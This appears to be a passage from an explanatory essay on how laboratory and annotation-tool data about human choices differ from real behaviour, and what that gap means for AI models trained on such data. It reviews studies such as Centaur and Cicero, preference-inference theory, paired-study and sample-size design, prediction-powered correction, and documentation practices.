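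Using these two numbers closed about 70 percent of the gap in squared error between the laboratory network and the best network trained on online choices. That is good evidence that much of the difference was noise and that the flexible network had partly learned how inattentive people choose. But Thomas and colleagues estimated both numbers from the online choices, so a developer with only laboratory data couldn't have calculated them. The 27.6 percent also can't be read as the share of people who were careless, because the data contain only the share choosing each gamble, and those shares could be much the same if everyone guessed some of the time.

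Why the online choices were noisier is unclear. Online participants made ten choices per problem and earned $0.75 plus a bonus, while the students made 25 and earned about 45 shekels on average, so the groups differed in practice and pay as well as setting. The laboratory is not necessarily the better standard. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which laboratory participants often ignored instructions, and Mechanical Turk workers did better on a similar attention check.

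The choices in both datasets are also very different from most financial decisions. Somebody choosing health insurance compares many policies, may have thousands of euros at stake, and doesn't know the probabilities. Correcting for noise makes one artificial setting resemble another, but a developer still wouldn't know how the same people would choose insurance.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, set out to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments, including gambles, memory tests and learning tasks, into text. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on it to predict each participant's next response, and called the result Centaur.

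The usual score for such a model is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each response people made. The table converts these averages back into probabilities, so a higher figure means better prediction. The specialised models are psychologists' models of the particular task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
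| Familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar type of task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none tested |

The new story used magic carpets instead of spaceships searching for treasure. The third row changes the structure of a task, and the fourth moves to a new kind of problem. Centaur beat the specialised model on new participants in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues had such a model for comparison.

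### What Centaur relies on

Centaur sees a participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models came from such patterns. Centaur still beat those models when the text no longer described the task, but did worse than them on some tasks when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

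Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for four of the tasks that Centaur predicted best. In one condition they left only the sequence of choices, and Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks. In another, they replaced the instructions with a command to choose J every time. A model that followed the command would have predicted J every time, but Centaur continued to predict people's actual choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Ignoring the command was the right way to predict these participants, who had never seen it, but it suggests that Centaur may be unreliable for developers who want to know how people would behave under new instructions.

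The evidence for a shortcut is mixed. Centaur predicted better with the full text than in any of Liu and Ding's altered conditions. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and replaced the details of what participants saw and the results they got with generic wording. This removed 75.7 percent of what the models had gained from training and left them predicting worse than chance. Past choices alone therefore can't account for their success. The models seem to use both the task and the participant's habits.

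Oh and Gobet's second finding matters more for ecological validity. All 14 models trained on Psych-101 beat the best language model without that training on new participants in familiar experiments, but only three of them did on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. Training on laboratory choices helped much less reliably with new experiments than with familiar ones.

### Predicting one choice or a whole session

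A model that predicts a person's next choice well can still be poor at simulating that person. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines a hundred times. The left machine pays more for the first 50 rounds, and the right one pays more after that. She plays the left machine until a few rounds after the change, then plays the right one for the rest. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of her 99 later choices, but a simulation that uses only this rule would never switch machines.

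Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play a game like this, feeding its own choices back to it. Centaur had predicted people's choices in the game better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less clearly to the change. In some runs it kept choosing the original machine, and in others it seemed to choose at random. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, it made many more errors than people do, such as still using the old rule after it had changed.

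Binz and colleagues had run similar checks with better results. In a task that tests how people explore unfamiliar options, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people 52.8, and it explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more choices left. Matching the average score is evidently not enough to show that a simulated participant behaves like a person. The slot-machine comparison by Namazova and colleagues also has a weakness, because its "human" choices came from a standard learning model.

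### From new experiments to ordinary life

If a model correctly predicts the results of a new experiment, it has done more than memorise the old ones. But this is weak evidence that it can predict behaviour in a shop or on a phone, because all the experiments share features that ordinary life lacks. In each one, somebody has recruited the participant, explained the options, fixed the number of rounds and begun recording. If being observed makes people more careful in every experiment, a model can learn that carefulness and predict new experiments correctly too.

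Brunswik's objection to sampling people but not situations applies here. Psych-101 covers many more tasks than most datasets do, but it includes only experiments with public data that researchers could turn into text. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out experiments that don't fit into words, and that the participants come mostly from Western, educated and rich populations. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) predicts a person's choices in one task from her choices in another, but both tasks are still experiments. A more relevant test would use a person's choices in an experiment to predict what she buys or clicks on the following week. Behaviour in economic games correlates only weakly with everyday generosity, which is a reason to expect modest results.

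### Partners, rivals and drivers

A system that will work with people needs a model of how they behave. Micah Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen. An agent trained only with copies of itself played as if its partner were equally efficient, and got in the way of real people. The researchers recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and trained a new agent with that model as its partner. The new agent scored higher with real people on average.

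The people who supplied the recordings and those who tested the agent came from the same online marketplace and played the same game. The recording setting therefore closely matched the test, though neither resembled a working kitchen. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues showed that an agent trained without human data, using a varied group of artificial partners that included half-trained ones, could do even better with people. For this game, varied partners seem to have mattered more than a faithful model of one kind of human player.

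Human records mattered more in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and betray one another. Learning to play perfectly against copies of itself isn't enough for an agent to beat people, because they have their own conventions about whom to trust. Meta's Cicero learned from more than 125,000 games on a website where people played for enjoyment. When it planned a move, it weighed the expected gain against a penalty for departing from what people would do, much like the penalty that keeps a chat model close to its starting point during training. Over 40 games in an online league in 2022, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

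Cicero was trained on natural records of the same activity it would take part in. Its success can't be credited to that alone, because it also had far more data than the Overcooked agents and used a different planning method. Nobody has trained it on the same number of games from paid participants to see whether it does worse.

Carmakers model other drivers with road logs, which avoid the low stakes of a driving simulator. In a public contest that Waymo began in 2023, a model receives about a second of recorded traffic and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score depends on how probable the real drivers' movements are among those versions, so a model doesn't have to reproduce exactly what was recorded. The logs can still be slightly unnatural because a car covered in sensors made every recording, and some drivers may keep their distance from it or test how it reacts.

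### AI users and real ones

Language models increasingly stand in for customers and survey respondents. A "digital twin" is a language model that uses information about a particular person to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with the people they modelled in 19 preregistered studies. Each twin had the person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, but the correlation between its new answers and the person's own was only about 0.2 on average. The twins also tended to be too rational and too stereotyped. Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (September 2026) likewise reported that digital twins don't yet reproduce the views of the people they model.

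Language models may also be unreliable for predicting average opinion, even though errors about individuals can cancel out. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and asked both people and language models to rate them. The models' ratings matched people's less closely than with the original wording, although the size of the drop varied between models. Agreement on well-known scenarios may therefore overstate how well a model will do on a company's own questions.

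Simulated customers can also mislead developers about how good an assistant is. In a study from early 2026, Preethi Seshadri and colleagues had real people and language models play customers of a retail assistant. The assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made the assistant look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. A developer who used them to find the assistant's weak points could end up working on the wrong problems.

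### Synthetic labels

Researchers who study preference learning often replace annotators with a formula. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared human and synthetic labels on a simulated two-legged figure that had to learn to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority decided the label. The synthetic labels came from a hand-written reward formula for the task, not a language model, and always favoured the clip with the higher score.

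Both methods provided labels in ten rounds. In the table, a score of 1 means the figure performed as well as one trained directly on the formula.

| Task | Human and synthetic labels agreed, first round | Score after one round: human / synthetic | Average score after the last round: human / synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
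| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

People's labels worked better than the formula's at first, when the figure mostly flailed about. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people could call a pair equal, whereas the formula always rated one higher. Once the figure moved competently, people's labels were less useful. A method that looks excellent with synthetic labels may therefore do worse with real annotators, and the problem appears late in training, when a developer has already paid for most of the labels.

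The comparison is biased towards the synthetic labels because the same formula produced both those labels and the final scores. A figure trained to walk using people's labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground. The formula would give it a lower score whether people had missed the difference or thought running was an acceptable way to cross the screen.

Choosing only the pairs on which people agreed most didn't reliably help. After one round, the walking score was 0.56, compared with 0.87 when pairs were chosen at random, and the running score was only slightly higher, at 1.08 compared with 1.01.

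### Reading wants from choices

To infer what people want, a system needs an assumption about how their wants lead to choices. The most common one is the Boltzmann rule, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann:

P(A) = exp(η × U(A)) / (exp(η × U(A)) + exp(η × U(B)))

U is how much the person values an option, and η is how consistently she chooses what she values more. When η is 0, she picks at random, and when it is very high, she almost always picks the option she values more. Peterson and colleagues used a rule of this form for their simpler networks. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same rule with r in place of η × U.

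Suppose a traveller values a direct train 2 units more than one with a change. At home, her η is 1 and she picks the direct train 88 percent of the time. In a laboratory, she has to get through a hundred such choices before her bus leaves, so her η falls to 0.2 and she picks the direct train only 60 percent of the time. A system that still uses an η of 1 will estimate from the laboratory choices that she values the direct train just 0.4 units more and is close to indifferent. If the extra fare for the direct train is worth 1 unit to her, the system will book the train with a change, even though she would prefer to pay for the direct one.

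Her choices alone can't reveal the mistake, because they depend only on the product of η and U. A calm person with weak preferences can choose in exactly the same way as a hurried person with strong ones.

The random guessing that Thomas and colleagues found obscures strong preferences more than weak ones. Applying their correction to a gamble that 60 percent of people would choose shrinks the inferred difference in value to 45 percent of its size. For a gamble that 99 percent would choose, it shrinks to 33 percent, so no single value of η can undo both reductions. If hurry instead weakened every preference by the same factor, the system would at least rank the options correctly and could multiply all its estimates by five.

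People may also change their goals while their behaviour is being recorded. Some people rejected more unfair offers because they believed they were training an AI, and a system using this rule would mistakenly infer that they cared less about money in general.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A better model of human error might seem to solve the problem, and one could hope to learn that model from the same behaviour. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this can't work without further assumptions. They described behaviour as the product of two things, what a person wants (R) and how she turns wants into actions (p):

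behaviour = p(R)

The system observes only the left side. Suppose a man orders dessert every time he eats out. At least three explanations fit.

| What he wants | How he acts on it | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Dessert | Chooses what he wants | Orders dessert |
| To avoid dessert | Always chooses the opposite of what he wants | Orders dessert |
| Nothing in particular | Orders dessert out of habit | Orders dessert |

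Watching him order a thousand more meals wouldn't show which of the three explanations is right, since they all predict the same orders. We can construct competing explanations in the same way for any behaviour, however complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The true account of a person's wants and biases, however long, already determines her behaviour, and a few extra lines can turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations in the table. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly more complicated than the true one, and may well be simpler, because they leave out the difference between what she wants and what she does by mistake.

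One could also ask the man whether he regrets the dessert. But his answer is more behaviour, and using it requires assuming that people who express regret usually mean it. This is a sensible assumption that people make about one another all the time. The proof shows that a developer must build in such assumptions to infer what people want, but it does not show that inference is hopeless. Even a perfect record of natural behaviour would therefore not be enough on its own.

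### How much a wrong model matters

Nobody has a perfect model of human error, so it matters how much a slightly wrong model distorts inferences about what people want. In 2022, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed that in the worst case a tiny error in the model of behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they considered reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model reliably helps.

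Under the Boltzmann rule, an occasional slip of the mouse distorts inferred values most when choices are almost unanimous. With η set to 1, raising the share choosing an option from 50 to 50.9 percent changes the inferred difference in value by less than 0.04, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent changes it by 2.3. Almost unanimous choices often concern the things people care about most, such as not getting hurt.

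The kind of error matters as well as its size. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2023 that a system can still rank plans correctly if it assumes the wrong η under the Boltzmann rule, but can infer the wrong reward if it misjudges how much people discount the future. A participant who takes €10 today over €15 next month may be impatient, or may doubt that the researcher will pay later. A system that mistakes that doubt for impatience would plan badly for someone saving in a bank she trusts.

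Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in 2021 that a person whose bias is known to the system can reveal more about her wants than a perfectly rational person, because a rational person often does the same thing for many different reasons. In the train example, a record of how long each choice took might let the system estimate η separately for rushed and unrushed choices. It would then attribute the traveller's 60 percent to hurry and book the direct train.

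## How to measure the gap and narrow it

A developer can measure the gap in preference data by having the same people judge the same kinds of answers in the annotation tool and in their own work, then comparing the results. Like the comparison of the traveller's rushed and unrushed choices, this shows how the same person chooses under different conditions.

### A paired study

Researchers can already record programmers' preferences while they work. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor add-on that displays two suggested pieces of code. The programmer accepts one with a keystroke, which counts as a vote, or ignores both and keeps typing. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.62 with a ranking from coding questions on Chatbot Arena, and at 0.1 or less with three standard coding tests.

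With at most ten models, the true correlation with Chatbot Arena could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The users, tasks and screen also differed, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference changed the ranking. A paired study would keep the people the same and change one feature at a time.

| Step | Whose code? | Can the programmer reject both suggestions? | What happens to the chosen code? |
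|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (annotation tool) | A stranger's | No | Nothing |
| 2 | A stranger's | Yes | Nothing |
| 3 | Her own, as she writes it | Yes | Nothing |
| 4 (ordinary work) | Her own, as she writes it | Yes | It goes into her program |

The models, instructions and display stay the same throughout. Each programmer does the steps in random order, a few days apart. The strangers' code in steps 1 and 2 comes from other participants' work in step 4, so every step has a similar mix of cases. Differences in people's choices between steps are then mostly response shift.

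The effect of one feature can depend on the others, so the developer should also work backwards from step 4, for example by removing the option to reject both suggestions. If this changes choices about as much as adding the option did in step 2, the order probably matters little. The study can't measure the effect of being observed, since everyone in it has agreed to take part.

List recommends a similar comparison for stakes, in which the same population answers a hypothetical question and makes the same choice for real money. List cites research with more than 13,000 participants, whose descriptions of their own preferences correlated only modestly with their paid choices. The descriptions also varied with demographics and cognitive ability in ways the paid choices didn't explain. A developer should therefore check whether the gap differs between groups of users before applying one correction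 to everybody.

### How many judgements it takes

Suppose a reward model agrees with 70 percent of people's choices in the annotation tool, and the developer wants to be able to detect a fall to 60 percent in their own work. The number of independent judgements needed in each setting is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.1² ≈ 356

Here 0.65 is the average of the two shares and 0.1 is the difference between them. The 1.96 sets the false positive rate of a two-sided test at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

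But judgements by the same person aren't independent. If each person makes m judgements and these correlate at ρ, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 20 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, which means about 1,030 judgements per setting from 52 people. Asking more people for fewer judgements each takes fewer judgements in total, since 100 people making five each would also be enough. Fewer than 36 people wouldn't be enough, however many judgements each person made.

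These figures assume different people in each setting. If the same people take part in both, some of the variation between them cancels out. The factor then becomes 2.9 − 20 × c, where c is the correlation between one person's judgements in different settings. About 320 judgements per setting are enough if c is also 0.1, and about 680 if c is 0.05. People's behaviour in economic games correlates so weakly with their behaviour elsewhere that it would be safer to plan for 1,030.

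Smaller differences take far more data to detect. Telling 65 percent from 60 percent takes about 1,470 independent judgements per setting, or nearly 4,300 if each person gives 20. Each step in the table will probably produce a smaller difference than the whole move from the tool to the editor, so a developer with a limited budget might start with steps 1 and 4 alone.

### Correcting a large dataset with a small one

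A developer who finds a gap doesn't have to throw the annotations away. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted observations:

estimate = average prediction on the large set + average of (observed − predicted) on the field set

Suppose a model trained on annotators' choices predicts which answer users will choose in 100,000 pairs from a live product. It predicts the longer answer in 68 percent of them. The developer also asks users to choose in 400 pairs drawn at random from the same product. The model predicts the longer answer in 67 percent of these, but users choose it in only 46 percent. The model's figure is 21 points too high in this sample, so the estimate for the whole product is 68 − 21 = 47 percent.

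The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (observed − predicted) / 400 + variance of predictions / 100,000)

If the model predicts 75 percent of the 400 choices correctly, the margin is 4.5 points, compared with 4.9 points for the 400 choices alone, so most of the precision comes from the field choices. If the model is right only 60 percent of the time, the margin grows to 5.9 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the predictions. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much weight to give the predictions, which can be zero.

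The more accurate the predictions, the fewer human labels researchers need. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with predictions, and 449 without, to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. Across their six examples, predictions reduced the number of labels needed by about 15 to 60 percent. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of trusted labels, and warns that researchers who count predictions as real labels will collect too few trusted ones.

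The field set has to be a random sample of the cases and people the developer wants to know about. In the galaxy example it was, because the researchers drew the labelled images at random from the full collection. Suppose instead that the 400 choices came from volunteers, who are more patient than most users and choose the longer answer 58 percent of the time. The estimate would be 59 percent, with a similar margin of error, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Choosing only difficult or disputed cases for the field set would cause a similar problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the set used to check an AI judge often differs from realistic use because researchers built it to study the judge's errors.

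Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, handle an unrepresentative sample by weighting the difference between each observed and predicted rating. They give more weight to kinds of people and answers that are rarer in the sample than in deployment, or whose ratings are more often missing. The estimate is valid if either the weights or the predictions are good enough. In partly simulated tests, the method tolerated more sampling bias than earlier ones. But it assumes that the same kind of person gives the same answer the same rating in both settings, so, like ordinary reweighting, it can't correct a response shift.

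The corrected figure is an average, so the developer still has to change the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 68 percent share means the longer answer scores 0.75 above the shorter one, and a 47 percent share means it scores 0.12 below. Subtracting the difference, 0.87, from the longer answer's score would roughly close the gap. If users want long explanations but short answers to factual questions, each kind of question needs its own correction and its own field sample.

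### Sampling the tasks

Brunswik preferred to make a study representative by drawing situations at random from a defined population. According to Dhami and colleagues, he also accepted quotas, though he called them a "primitive type of coverage".

*The RepVig framework* used both methods to test symptom checkers. The researchers collected 8,794 posts from an online forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms. They drew posts at random until they had filled quotas based on what people usually enter into such apps, for example five cases of muscle or bone pain and one of chest pain. They corrected typing errors and units but otherwise kept the original wording. Twelve symptom checkers judged the urgency of these 45 cases correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for 45 cases written by clinicians. The app that did best on the clinicians' cases came joint seventh on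 the forum cases.

The new cases were still tidier than those in real use. The researchers rejected 423 of the 526 posts they reviewed, some for having too little detail. People also type vague descriptions into symptom checkers, so the apps may do worse than 68 percent in practice.

The developer of a chat assistant first has to define the population, such as every request made in March, including those where the user closed the window without reacting. The developer then samples from all requests if every request should count equally, or samples users first and then one request from each if every user should count equally. The two methods can give very different results when a few people use the product all day.

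Some requests are too private to show to annotators. Hammond's alternative to using real cases was to build artificial ones with the same statistical properties. In a study that Dhami and colleagues describe, 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 roads from ten features, such as lane width. Most of the values came from highway records, so features that occur together on real roads also occurred together in the study. A developer could similarly invent requests in which topic, length and urgency are related as they are in real ones.

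### Which features to reproduce

*Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* recommends matching the participants, the conditions and the kind of thinking a task requires to those in the real setting. How realistic a task looks is a poor guide to whether it requires the same kind of thinking. In the donation games, making the recipient a charity didn't improve the prediction of real gifts, but having people earn the money did.

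A feature is worth reproducing if it changes people's choices and the developer wants the system to reflect that change. For a travel assistant, the decisions might look like this:

| Feature of real use | Reproduce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own question | Yes | She knows what she needs from the answer |
| Freedom to ignore both answers | Yes | A forced choice can look like a preference |
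| Little time to read | If a pilot study finds an effect | Hurried users may want shorter answers |
| Noise on the platform | Probably not | It makes choices less consistent but is unlikely to favour either answer |
| One answer appearing before the other | No, if the data is for training content | People may choose the faster answer |

Chi and colleagues made the last of these decisions by holding back both suggestions until the slower one was ready. But people were less likely to accept either suggestion after a long wait, so the researchers also chose faster pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

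Developers can also combine natural and artificial features in a study's design. In a 1937 study of how people judge faces, Brunswik and a colleague systematically combined facial features but left out unrealistic faces. A developer could similarly vary the length and accuracy of responses separately, and leave out combinations that the product never generates.

### What field data costs

Field data often contains private material. Chi and colleagues always recorded the type of file, the length of the code, the waiting time and the position of each suggestion, but recorded the code itself only if the user's privacy settings allowed it. A university ethics board approved the project, and the researchers released only a small set of examples that two of them had checked by hand. Such limits make the data harder for others to reuse.

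Asking for consent changes who takes part and how they behave, but researchers need a justification for not asking. List cites the Belmont Report, the 1979 foundation of American research ethics. The report allows researchers to withhold information if the study can't work otherwise, the undisclosed risks are minimal, and they plan to inform participants afterwards where appropriate. US regulations let an ethics board waive consent on similar terms. They mainly cover federally funded research, so a company testing its own product may have to arrange its own review.

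List also argues that companies already change products for millions of people without asking them, so a change made as an experiment at least produces evidence. That is a reasonable defence of comparing two versions the company would be happy to release. It doesn't justify giving half the users a more flattering chatbot to see whether they become dependent on it.

When an outcome takes months to appear, a developer could ask 5,000 people to rate career advice immediately and ask a random 300 of them again after six months. The early ratings serve as the predictions and the later ones as the field set. If 80 percent of the 5,000 are satisfied at first, and satisfaction among the 300 falls 19 points, from 81 to 62 percent, the estimate for all 5,000 after six months is 61 percent. This works only if the people who answer the second survey are like those who don't. Hindsight feedback is faster,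 but any errors in the simulated outcome remain. Meta's correlation of 0.95 between predicted and live reactions is little evidence that delayed outcomes can be predicted as well, because users give hearts straight away.

Rare cases may never appear in a field sample. If one request in 10,000 involves an overdose, a random sample of 10,000 requests has a 37 percent chance of containing none. The developer has to stage such cases, report them separately, and weight them by their real frequency in any overall average. *The RepVig framework* acknowledges that its sample probably misses rare and atypical illnesses, and notes that questioning people with urgent symptoms for more detail would be unethical.

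### The case for keeping artificial data

List mainly argues that laboratory and field data make up for each other's weaknesses. In a laboratory, researchers control the options and the information but not who agrees to take part. A natural field experiment avoids that problem because researchers study whoever would have been there anyway, but they have to accept the environment as it is.

Causes are harder to establish in the field than in a laboratory. Researchers need to assign participants at random and ensure that they receive the version they were assigned, don't affect one another, and don't drop out for reasons related to the result. Researchers can enforce these conditions in a laboratory, but in a live product, someone assigned short answers may see a colleague's long ones, switch to another model, or stop using the product.

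Artificial data is most justified when a developer can't responsibly test something in the field. A developer can show a pharmacist a wrong dose in an annotation tool to test whether she notices it, but no company should show that dose to parents. Artificial data is also the only kind a developer can collect before a product exists.

Even when researchers control what appears on the screen, participants may understand the task differently than intended. List gives the example of games that participants play only once. Researchers use them to rule out generosity meant to build a reputation, but people may still play as if they will meet again, because in ordinary life they usually do. An annotator asked for the better answer may likewise choose the one she thinks the client wants.

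A developer also can't use List's argument to decide how to divide a budget, but the correction formula gives some guidance. In the example with 400 field choices, doubling the 100,000 predictions leaves the margin of error at 4.5 points, while doubling the field choices reduces it to 3.2. Once the set of predictions is this large, additional money is better spent on the field sample.

### What the documentation should record

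Even small details of a setting can matter to someone who reuses the data. List cites an experiment in which cooperation halved when researchers called the same game the "Wall Street Game" instead of the "Community Game". List also asks researchers to state which type of experiment they ran, and Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset must contain for others to check its consistency. Together with the other evidence on recording settings, this suggests that a dataset's documentation should record:

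- which users, product and period the data is meant to inform
- how the developer recruited and paid people, how many refused or dropped out, and whom the developer filtered out
- the exact instructions and examples, and what people knew about the recording and the training
- where the tasks came from, how the developer sampled them, and which ones it rejected
- which models wrote the answers, and when
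- what was on the screen, including the order of the answers, any option to skip or declare a tie, and any time limit
- what depended on the choice, and whether people saw the outcome before judging
- an anonymous identifier and the time taken for each judgement
- which items the developer repeated or reworded to check consistency
- any comparison with field data, including the size of the gap and its margin of error
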